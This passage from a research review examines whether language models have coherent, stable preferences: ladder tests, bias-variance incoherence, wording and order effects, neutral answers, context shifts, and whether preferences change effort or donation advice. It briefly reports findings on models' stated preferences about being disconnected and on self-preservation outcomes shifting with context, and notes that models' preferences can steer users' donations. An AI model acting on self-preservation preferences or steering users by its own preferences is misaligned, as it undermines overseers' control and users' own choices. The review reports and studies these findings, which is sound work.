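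*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports a test that varies the intensity of a scenario and counts it against a model if its choices don't change. Eight models faced six kinds of trade-off in which one option earned the most points. Choices changed significantly with intensity in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off.

The ladders are another source of uncertainty. Only 9 of the 146 clearly passed the check for unintended changes. The result was inconclusive for another 115, which the researchers kept unless they failed a different check. Most of the final ladders may therefore vary more than one property. For example, a more ambitious version of a policy may also be more expensive or more divisive, and 29 of the 100 ladders concern American politics. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders on which it got the highest score, and it may have found its own phrasing easier to judge consistently.

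Ajayi and colleagues found that curves about life and species passed most often, and curves about religion and personal freedom least often. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but the final set contains only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a badly worded step could account for much of the difference.

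### Order in the average and in the single case

Two further measures show that the failures are mostly departures from a clear trend. The first is the share of variation explained by the closest curve that never changes direction, found by isotonic regression. It averaged 93%, whereas seven numbers in random order would average at most about 53%. The curve can either rise or fall, so a high share doesn't establish that the trend goes the right way.

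The second measure tests how well a formula can predict the model's choices from only the step's number and the identity of the comparison statement. The researchers fitted the formula to 80% of the pairings of a step with a comparison statement and tested it on the rest. Its score, called AUC, is based on pairs of random trials, one in which the model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't. AUC is the chance that the formula gives the first trial a higher probability of that choice. Guessing would score 50%.

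The average score was 91.8%. It fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the step numbers, so about 25 points come from the order of the steps. The shuffled score is still above 50% because some comparison statements are easier to beat than others. The result was significant for about 95% of model-ladder combinations, so the models' choices contain information about how good each step is. But the formula assumes that each step up has the same effect, so it can predict well even when individual curves contain dips. For GLM-4.5 Base, the step numbers improved prediction on 99% of ladders, although about 90% of its curves failed.

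Utilities that combine many answers look even more orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to outcomes that differed in how many people or animals were saved. The utilities almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Numbers are easier to compare than qualities such as the comfort of a car. Each fitted utility also draws on comparisons with many other outcomes, so one mistaken comparison has little effect.

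Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examine what such averaging can hide. They asked five models which of two short stories described the worse moral violation. In each story, someone breaks one of seven principles, such as loyalty or sanctity. The stories came in six groups, graded by severity, and each model saw every group in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the first token, so the models did not reason before answering.

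The models' majority choices fit a single ranking of the principles in 36 of the 60 sets. Random choices would do so about 0.24% of the time, so this is strong evidence of some structure. But a model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which were from GPT-5.2.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, which may be too strong, since the stories differ between sets and an average over many stories could reveal a general tendency that no single set shows clearly. Still, the average ranking is a poor guide to how a model will choose in a particular case. The same caution applies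 to utilities fitted to 500 outcomes, because they also summarise many comparisons.

### Model size and reasoning compared

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of curves that never fell and the share with a significant upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, no reasoning | Never fell, with reasoning | Rose significantly, no reasoning | Rose significantly, with reasoning |
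|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent on this test. The three GPT-5.4 models increase in size from Nano to Mini to Standard, but Mini scored best both with and without reasoning. Two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0% and 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning.

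These results don't show that size has no effect, because models of different sizes also differ in their training. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation itself may make preferences more coherent. To test this, researchers would need models of several sizes that were all trained the same way.

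Reasoning made a large difference in the GPT-5.4 family. It raised Nano's score by 33 percentage points, twice the gap between Nano and Standard when neither used reasoning. Among the other three models, Opus 4.6 gained 4 points, Nemotron gained 2, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid lost 9, an average loss of 1 point.

Some of the gains may also have come from flatter curves. In all six models, fewer curves rose significantly when reasoning was on. If reasoning makes a model settle firmly on one side of a comparison, it will choose that side at most of the seven steps, so the curve has fewer chances to fall. It would be useful to also report the share of curves that rise significantly and never fall.

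The conditions with and without reasoning differed in other ways too. With reasoning on, the prompt told the model to take its time and reason through the question. The GPT-5.4 family, which had the largest gains, also had the least room to reason. The researchers limited output to 150 tokens for Nano and Mini and 200 for Standard, but allowed the other reasoning models 3,000. The analysis drops replies without a readable answer, so if the limit included hidden reasoning, the GPT-5.4 results may leave out questions that needed more thought.

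The base model's score of 10.1% is also hard to compare with the others, because the researchers scored it from its probabilities instead of its answers. Probabilities can reveal a small dip that a model's most likely answer would hide. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which has gone through post-training, scored 79.5% without reasoning, but given the different scoring methods, this gap doesn't establish that post-training creates most of the coherence. In an appendix, the researchers attribute the base model's low score to strong trends in the wrong direction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own test for upward trends, which was significant for 87.4% of the base model's curves.

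An experiment on investment choices gives another reason to doubt that reasoning always helps. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, four small models explained their reasoning before choosing between portfolios. Their choices generally became more decisive, but their bias toward one position grew in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. Cancelling Qwen's bias would take an advantage of about 1.0 percentage point in expected return without reasoning, and about 1.9 points with it. This figure rose because Qwen's decision precision roughly doubled while its bias grew by a larger factor. Reasoning may increase the bias by producing an argument for whichever option the model already favoured because of its position.

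### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask a related question about mistakes. When an AI system fails, is it consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or does it fail in a different way each time? They answer it by dividing error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between a model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. Incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if almost all of its error comes from inconsistency.

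Suppose a model tries to repair a program 30 times, and we score each attempt 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If 27 attempts pass, the average score is 0.9. The squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total error is 0.10. The incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total error, is 90%. If only 3 attempts pass, the variance is still 0.09, but the squared bias is 0.81 and the incoherence is 10%. A model that is nearly always right can therefore have high incoherence.

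The researchers tested three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The models answered science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 attempts at each. When the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. Difficulty could explain this, because models reason for longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong.

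To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each science question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Splitting attempts at programming tasks by number of actions gave the same result. But longer reasoning may not cause the incoherence, since some attempts may be long because the model keeps switching between answers.

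The most direct evidence about adding computation comes from the settings that control how much a model reasons. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate on science questions and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The paper's main finding, that incoherence grows with reasoning, is therefore about how long models happen to reason, and does not mean that giving a model a larger budget makes it less consistent.

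As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or increased, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Part of this may follow from how incoherence is defined. On a single pass-or-fail test, it equals the pass rate, so a model that goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding becomes more incoherent by this measure.

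Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, so the goal was known exactly. Larger networks ended closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

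A third way to add computation is to combine several attempts. The researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is harder to use for actions, because some, such as deleting a file, can't be undone.

### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent preferences

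Hägele and colleagues define bias relative to a correct result, but a preference between two outcomes usually has no correct answer. A model can also make inconsistent errors while its preferences stay the same. Similarly, an engineer who always wants her bridges to stand may still make a different arithmetic mistake in each design, which would give her errors high variance.

A model's preferences can also be incoherent even if its choices never vary, as when it always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model with a stable utility function but limited decision precision will vary its answers when two outcomes have nearly equal utility.

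The two quantities are most similar in the questions about AI safety, some of which ask what a model would want. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers in almost every sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. The inconsistency here concerns a stated preference, whereas an inconsistent answer to a chemistry question is usually a mistake.

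The distinction also affects what we can expect more computation to fix. Averaging many answers would show which option Sonnet 4 chooses more often, if it favours either. It would not make a model with cyclic preferences more coherent, because every sample would contain the same cycle.

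## Whether preferences hold when wording, options or role change

Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how the model would answer a different phrasing. A preference between two outcomes should hold under any change to the question that doesn't alter the outcomes. Psychologists call this kind of requirement measurement invariance.

When a wine judge scores the same bottles on several occasions, some of her scores will differ by chance, and this noise averages out over enough tastings. She may also favour whichever wine she tastes first. Repeating the tasting in the same order won't remove that bias, but changing the order will reveal it. And she may prefer red wine with steak and white wine with fish. This is a real dependence on context that will recur at every dinner, so a single ranking of all the bottles would describe her badly even though her preferences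 are orderly.

Researchers can separate the same three effects in language models: noise, bias toward a letter or position, and real effects of context. Repeating an identical question gives them a baseline for noise. Swapping the outcomes shows whether a preference stays with the letter or position, which indicates bias, or moves with the outcomes, as a real effect of context would.

### Rewording the question

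Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini hold under five kinds of change to the prompt. They translated the questions from English into six other languages. They altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They asked which option the model would select instead of which it preferred, and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the questions after long records of software work. They then measured the correlation between the mean utilities from each version of the prompt, and describe the correlations as high for all five kinds of change.

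The researchers used the software records to test whether preferences drift as unrelated text accumulates. Each record contains a description of a fault, some code and a proposed repair. The researchers tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points in the text, and the trend lines for GPT-4o-mini had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. They consider this drift minimal, but if the slopes are per point, the steepest would add up to about 0.6 over the whole record, which is enough to reverse a close comparison.

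The researchers used randomly generated utilities as a baseline, to show that arbitrary rankings don't produce high correlations. A model can easily beat this baseline just by ranking disasters at the bottom and cures at the top each time. The table gives invented utilities for six outcomes under two wordings.

| Outcome | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for malaria | 3.0 | 2.4 |
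| A cure for tuberculosis | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| You receive a horse | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| You receive a kayak | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| A famine | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| A war | −3.0 | −2.4 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.96, but the second wording reverses all three close comparisons. If the difference between two utilities has a variance of 1, the model chooses the malaria cure over the tuberculosis cure 73% of the time under the first wording and 27% under the second.

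Reversals of this size would change exchange rates substantially. Suppose the utility curves for lives in two countries both have k = 0.5, and their values of h differ by 0.6. One life in the first country has the same utility as about 3.3 in the second. If a new wording reverses the difference, one life in the second country has the same utility as about 3.3 in the first.

A correlation between wordings is easier to interpret next to the correlation between two runs of the same wording. Jee and Shaw (2026) report both in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. They had eight models choose between pairs of films from a list of 200. When they repeated the procedure with the same wording, the average correlation between rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model. They then asked four of the models which film they preferred, which they liked more, and which was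 closer to their taste. The average correlation between these rankings ranged from 0.84 to 0.88, so rewording the question changed the rankings little more than repeating it did.

Jee and Shaw also asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. This isn't a failure of invariance, because the question is different. A critic who loves *Pather Panchali*, a 1955 Indian art film that ranked near the top, might well recommend something else to a general audience.

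Rewording can also change how decisively a model answers without much effect on what it prefers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describing the investment portfolios in neutral sentences reduced the decision precision of Qwen 3 8B by 40%, but its estimated risk aversion only rose from 0.0031 to 0.0036. For the larger Qwen 3 14B, the same change reduced decision precision by 5% and lowered risk aversion more substantially, from 0.0033 to 0.0021. Counting altered answers would not distinguish a loss of precision from a change in risk aversion.

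Translation seems to affect individual measurements more than comparisons between models. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) repeated 18 dilemmas in English translation with eight models. The models' measured profiles changed, but the Claude Opus and Claude Haiku models it compared kept their relative order. It concludes that researchers should treat the language of a prompt as a measurement condition.

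### Option order and the form of the answer

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a way of expressing indifference, and some later evidence fits this. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gave an open-weight model the same options in two orders and measured its certainty by having it judge each option separately. Reordering the options changed the model's answer more often when it was less certain, and mostly affected which of its few highest-ranked options it chose.

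In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Qwen3 4B, a small model, chose between a short-term and a long-term reward, given a stated time horizon. The order of the options had almost no effect when the horizon was six months or ten years. For horizons of one to five years, swapping the options changed the share of long-term choices by up to 100 percentage points, whether the long-term reward was $100,000 or $500,000. Indifference can't easily explain this, because a model that was indifferent at $100,000 should have preferred the long-term reward at $500,000 in either order.

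*Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that the order of options can lead models to choose a strictly worse one. It also reports that position bias was typically stronger than gender bias. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, by contrast, order never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. The better option may be easier to recognise when two numbers describe each one.

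The form of the answer can produce a similar bias. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether a doctor should lie to a patient, and "no" again when asked whether she should refrain from lying. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, argues that such contradictions come from the way the question presents its answers, and that the model's underlying moral judgement stays the same.

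A stricter test is to elicit the same preference in two different ways. For example, someone might prefer a 90% chance of $10 to a 10% chance of $90, but price the first gamble at $9 and the second at $12. If she prefers more money to less, no utility function fits these answers, because her preferences form a cycle. She prefers the first gamble to the second, considers the second as good as $12, prefers $12 to $9, and considers $9 as good as the first gamble.

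*llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for this kind of inconsistency. Every model became more consistent at its highest reasoning setting, but substantial inconsistency remained. Anthropic's models improved the most and OpenAI's the least. A provider's reasoning setting may change several things at once, so the improvement may not come from longer reasoning alone. Refusals and the order of the options are unlikely to explain the result.

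### Survey questions and cover letters

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested a wider range of changes on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They studied cultural alignment, which is how closely a model's answers match the values of people in a particular country.

The models first answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The answer options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" in some versions and in the reverse order in others. The models replied either with the number of an option or with its full text. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries.

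The second experiment concerned hiring. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into pairs expressing opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models rated the letters while the researchers varied the format, the scale, the role in the prompt and whether the model had to explain its reasoning first.

| Change | Range of effect sizes | Dimensions with a significant effect (p < 0.05) |
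|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Rating scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| Role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the effect sizes for the scale and the role measure the spread across three conditions, while the others measure the difference between two. Still, reasoning had a large effect on some dimensions. The effect of 0.770 was for letters that stressed long-term or short-term thinking.

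Some of these changes are more relevant than others. Reversing a list of answers should make no difference. But a model that must give reasons performs more computation before it answers, so its answer may reflect something it would otherwise have missed. A hiring manager and a career coach might also look for different things in a letter, although Khan and colleagues chose these roles because they shouldn't lead to different views of its quality. The survey results are the clearest evidence of instability, but they come from rating scales. A model can apply labels such as "rather important" inconsistently even if it compares outcomes consistently.

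### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues also re-examined the claim that GPT-4o values lives differently in different countries. They compared every pair of 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, using two rating scales. The four-point scale required GPT-4o to favour one country and produced a hierarchy. The five-point scale added "no preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose that answer in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score.

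Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the hierarchy was a response to the format and not a stable preference. The result does show that GPT-4o doesn't express the hierarchy unless it is forced to choose. But a single set of utilities could produce both results. Suppose three countries have utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the model, when allowed to, reports no preference between countries whose utilities differ by less than 0.5. It will rank the countries when forced to choose, and call them all equal when it has a neutral option.

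The neutral answer may also come from training. Developers have good reason to teach a model that all lives are equal, and the model could learn to say so without applying the principle elsewhere. Offering unequal numbers, such as one life in Japan or ten in the United States, while keeping the neutral option would help test this. A model that values lives equally should save the ten. If it answered "no preference" again, it would be declining to compare lives at all. Some decisions don't allow that, such as which of two patients gets a hospital's only ventilator.

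Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied neutral answers in 24 models. They compared how models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice, under two procedures. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values the model considered more important in the abstract. For what they call revealed preferences, they used 3,000 written dilemmas, such as whether to lie to save a sick child, and recorded which values the model's choices favoured. (The models only named an action here and did not carry it out.)

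When the models had to choose in both procedures, agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models. The researchers then allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and excluded them from the ranking. The models gave these neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions. Agreement rose markedly in the remaining comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation increased from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

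This suggests that forced choice mixes strong preferences with answers that mean very little. If a model strongly prefers one option in a third of the pairs and picks a letter more or less arbitrarily in the rest, the arbitrary answers add noise to its ranking. Removing them leaves the pairs in which it has a clear preference. Agreement under this procedure also tended to be higher in more capable models (rank correlation 0.58 across 16 models), but there was no such relationship when both procedures forced a choice.

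When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models, partly because too few decisive answers remained. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral in 98% of the dilemmas would have only about 60 decisive answers from which to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero could then reflect a shortage of data as easily as a conflict between the model's stated values and its choices in the dilemmas.

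"Equal preference" and "depends" also mean different things. Someone may say that the importance of honesty relative to privacy depends on the situation and still have a firm opinion about every situation. She is not indifferent, and she might not have a preferential gap either. A utility function over the abstract values would misrepresent her, but one over complete situations might fit her well.

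Adding a neutral option doesn't remove the effects of order. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model answered questions designed to detect social stereotypes, and could reply that the answer was unknown. It chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first, and about 95% in the other two positions. Position alone caused the model to switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions. Most of these switches cancelled out, so testing only one order still gave a nearly correct overall rate of abstention.

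### Changing the task

The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* surrounded the questions with unrelated text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik and colleagues instead had five models choose between A and B while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a neutral condition, the models saw only the question. They could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The researchers repeated both experiments with single-token answers and found the same general patterns.

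In their first experiment, the researchers asked models which of two countries had better "vibes", cooler people or a higher life expectancy, among other traits. They compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, which gave 300 comparisons. The context significantly changed the choices between countries in 37% of these. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also had a significant effect in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature.

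The shifts also went in the same direction in all five models, which noise would not produce. Compared with its own average, each model favoured richer countries more in the neutral condition and poorer countries more when writing a video script. A question without a task therefore does not reveal a neutral default. The researchers describe it as one more context, with a formal style of reasoning like that of a school essay.

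In each context, the second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including averted deaths in seven world regions, sums of money, rescued animals, disasters, and events that affect AI systems. The average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96, so the broad order hardly changed. As in the invented example of the six outcomes, there was still a good deal of movement despite the high correlation.

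| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed significantly between contexts | Lowest rank correlation among human-life outcomes | Median change in utility ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.68 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0.59 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 0.42 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 0.87 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 0.96 | 3.68× |

Trhlik and colleagues found that the ranks of world events such as nuclear war were the most stable, while those of animal welfare, human life and self-preservation moved most. The pattern differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked deaths in different regions in almost the same order in every context, but moved them relative to other outcomes. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions, compared with two when writing a video script and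 none in the other contexts.

The last column shows how much trade-offs change between contexts. Suppose that in one context averting a death has a utility of 2.0 and $1 million has a utility of 1.0, a ratio of 2. If the utilities are 2.4 and 0.6 in another context, the ratio is 4, so it has changed by a factor of 2. For every pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest ratio across the five contexts by the smallest. The median change, averaged over the models, was a factor of 2.47.

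This figure probably overstates the effect of context. It compares the extremes of five estimates, so noise alone would push it above 1, and a ratio can change greatly when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. It also compares utilities, whereas the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* compare quantities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* states that the monetary equivalent of a human life can nearly double between contexts, but this would follow only if utility were proportional to money. The changes in rank don't depend on that assumption and are better evidence that a model's preferences vary with its task.

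Reframing a question can also change what the model is choosing between. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple games, and most models favoured equal splits. Hiding the social context shifted their choices toward maximising the payoff. We wouldn't call a person's preferences unstable if she showed the same shift because she shares money with other people but not with an account number.

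### Whose preferences these are

Mazeika and colleagues made a model answer as a politician by starting the question with little more than "You are Joe Biden". The resulting utilities belong to the character rather than to the underlying network. The answers the model gives when the prompt names no one may also belong to a character, the assistant that developers created in post-training.

One interpretation of the evidence is that language models have no values to find. If a model's ranking of a human life depends on whether it is writing an essay or a news article, it may just be reproducing the opinions that usually appear in such texts. Khan and colleagues lean toward this view, describing model outputs as largely constructed in response to how the models are questioned. Instructions also have unreliable effects. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking of values into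 its system prompt, its choices in the dilemmas often agreed with that ranking less than before. This happened with all the Claude models.

Alternatively, a model's values may depend on its role, as the wine judge's preferences depend on the meal. A utility function U(x, r) could describe such a model, where x is the outcome and r is the role. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives this interpretation some support, because it found that context changed choices much more than paraphrasing did, and moved different models in the same direction. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also found that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one. Some of its questions concern facts, such as the populations of places. If several rankings help there too, they may reflect different sources of error rather than different values.

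Conditional values are a useful idea only if there are few roles and many choices. If every new prompt counts as a new role, U(x, r) fits any behaviour, which is Shah's objection again. With the five contexts and 50 outcomes, 250 utilities have to account for choices between 6,125 pairs, which is a meaningful restriction. A harder test would be to fit the utilities for a role with one set of prompts, then use them to predict the model's choices when new prompts put it in the same role.

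It is also possible that the assistant has one set of preferences and sets them aside when it writes for others, as a speechwriter does. This would reconcile the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found with the shifts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. After the software records, the model answered a separate question about which outcome it preferred, whereas in the writing tasks it chose what suited the article or essay. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks its user expects. Researchers could investigate this by letting a model finish the article and then asking which outcome it would choose itself.

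## Whether elicited preferences guide what a model does

A person can have a clear preference and never act on it. If we ask her whether she would rather hear that a distant town has built a library or a swimming pool, she may choose the library every time, yet never give an hour of her time to either project. The utilities that researchers fit to a language model's choices could likewise rank outcomes without guiding what the model does. The open-text questions in *Utility Engineering* don't settle whether the utilities guide action, because there too the model only names an option.

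To find out whether an outcome motivates someone, we can attach it to a task and see whether their work changes. Suppose an employer wants to know whether her staff care which charity receives the firm's profits. She should give them the same job each time and change only the charity, and whoever assesses the work shouldn't know which charity was at stake. She also needs to know that the staff can do the job better or worse than usual, because a job like stamping envelopes would look the same however much they cared.

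### Writing for a good cause

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman ran a test of this kind on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first used the Thurstonian method to fit utilities to each model's choices, separately for four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving a certain number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of policy proposals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

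The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation programme to save 60 giant pandas, if the judges picked the model's text as the best. The researchers wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes, and could declare a tie.

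Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties. The text written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the pairs with a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). It had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but these individual tests could detect only large advantages. A typical combination had about 138 pairs with a winner, and the text for the high-ranked outcome would have needed to win about 64% of them to show an advantage after correction for multiple tests. The overall figure can detect smaller effects. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the text for the high-ranked outcome would win only about three more pairs than it lost in every 100, counting ties.

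Several other comparisons used the same tasks and judges.

| Comparison | Share of untied pairs won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Appeal for maximum effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
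| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the effort comparison, success would fund the children's hospital under both prompts, and one also included an appeal to produce the strongest text possible. This appeal reliably improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also changed the texts in ways that don't depend on the judges' opinions. It lengthened incident reports by 66 words on average, while replacing a low-ranked outcome with a high-ranked one lengthened them by fewer than 2.

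### Other explanations for the missing effect

The models wrote texts that the judges preferred when given an appeal for effort, which counts against the possibility that they were already doing their best without it. The appeal also answers the objection that a model that cared about every life might try as hard as it could for both outcomes, since saving one person from Norway is good even if the model ranks it near the bottom. We would then see no difference between the two outcomes. But such a model would also have tried as hard as it could for the children's hospital, so an appeal for effort would have added nothing.

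This reasoning assumes that the appeal worked by increasing effort. The models might instead have treated it as a style instruction. The prompt called for something better than "a default or merely adequate essay", which a model could interpret as a request for greater length and rarer words. The experiment would then show that the models can vary their style on request, but not that they had been making less than full effort.

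A model might also not believe that the sponsor exists. A reader raised this about *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on the experiment. The reply points out that harmful outcomes, such as research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups, appeared in the same competition prompts and did reduce quality. It adds that when the models reasoned in writing, they seldom expressed suspicion and more often took the scenario at face value, as judged by two other language models.

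The harmful outcomes show that the models took account of the sentence about funding. They are weaker evidence that the models believed it, because developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons whether or not a request seems genuine. A model could therefore respond to the sentence without believing it. Researchers could test for belief more directly by looking for signs of it in the models' internal activity.

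The harmful outcomes also complicate the claim that preferences had no effect. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them, but did not include them in the fitted rankings. If the rankings had included them, the models would presumably have placed a bioweapons programme below almost everything else. Preferences could then explain the lower quality, at least for the outcomes the models least prefer.

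The main comparison shows a hint of the same pattern. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, the high-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that this came entirely from the policy proposals and seems to reflect worse writing for policies the models ranked low. A larger difference in utility did not reliably predict a win in the data as a whole, or for any single task or kind of outcome, so the 57.3% result may be due to chance. Still, the evidence that attractive outcomes don't improve a model's work is stronger than the evidence that unattractive ones don't harm it.

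None of the controls addresses the possibility that training has taught models to work equally well no matter who benefits. Developers want a translation to be equally good whether it will help pandas or cockroaches. If training succeeds at this, a model's preferences about outcomes could affect its other decisions but not the quality of its translations.

The same problem limits what standard tests can show. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that appeals for effort did not change scores on questions in advanced science, mathematics and programming, which suggests that the models already do their best on them. On one programming test, Zhou and Ackerman found that models solved 57.7% of problems when success would lead to a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no incentive. These figures are weak evidence about motivation, because nothing else the researchers tried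 changed the scores either.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes work as incentives. Their results support this for the seven models and four writing tasks they tested. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference, though the researchers tested this only for essays. They did not test the most capable models available and acknowledge that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings.

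### Advice, refusals and test scores

A model has more discretion when a user asks for its advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied the preferences of five unnamed leading models among 72 entities to which a user might donate. Each model chose between every pair of entities and separately ranked 36 of them in a single answer. In every model, the ranking from the pairwise choices had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the direct ranking.

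In new conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The resulting rankings correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The researchers hadn't told the models to act on their preferences, but they did acknowledge in the first question that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own judgment.

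This is good evidence that a preference expressed in one conversation can affect the advice a user gets in another. It is weaker evidence of motivation, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. A model that had learned which organisations people usually praise could answer both from that knowledge. Either way, the user's money goes to the organisation that the model ranks higher.

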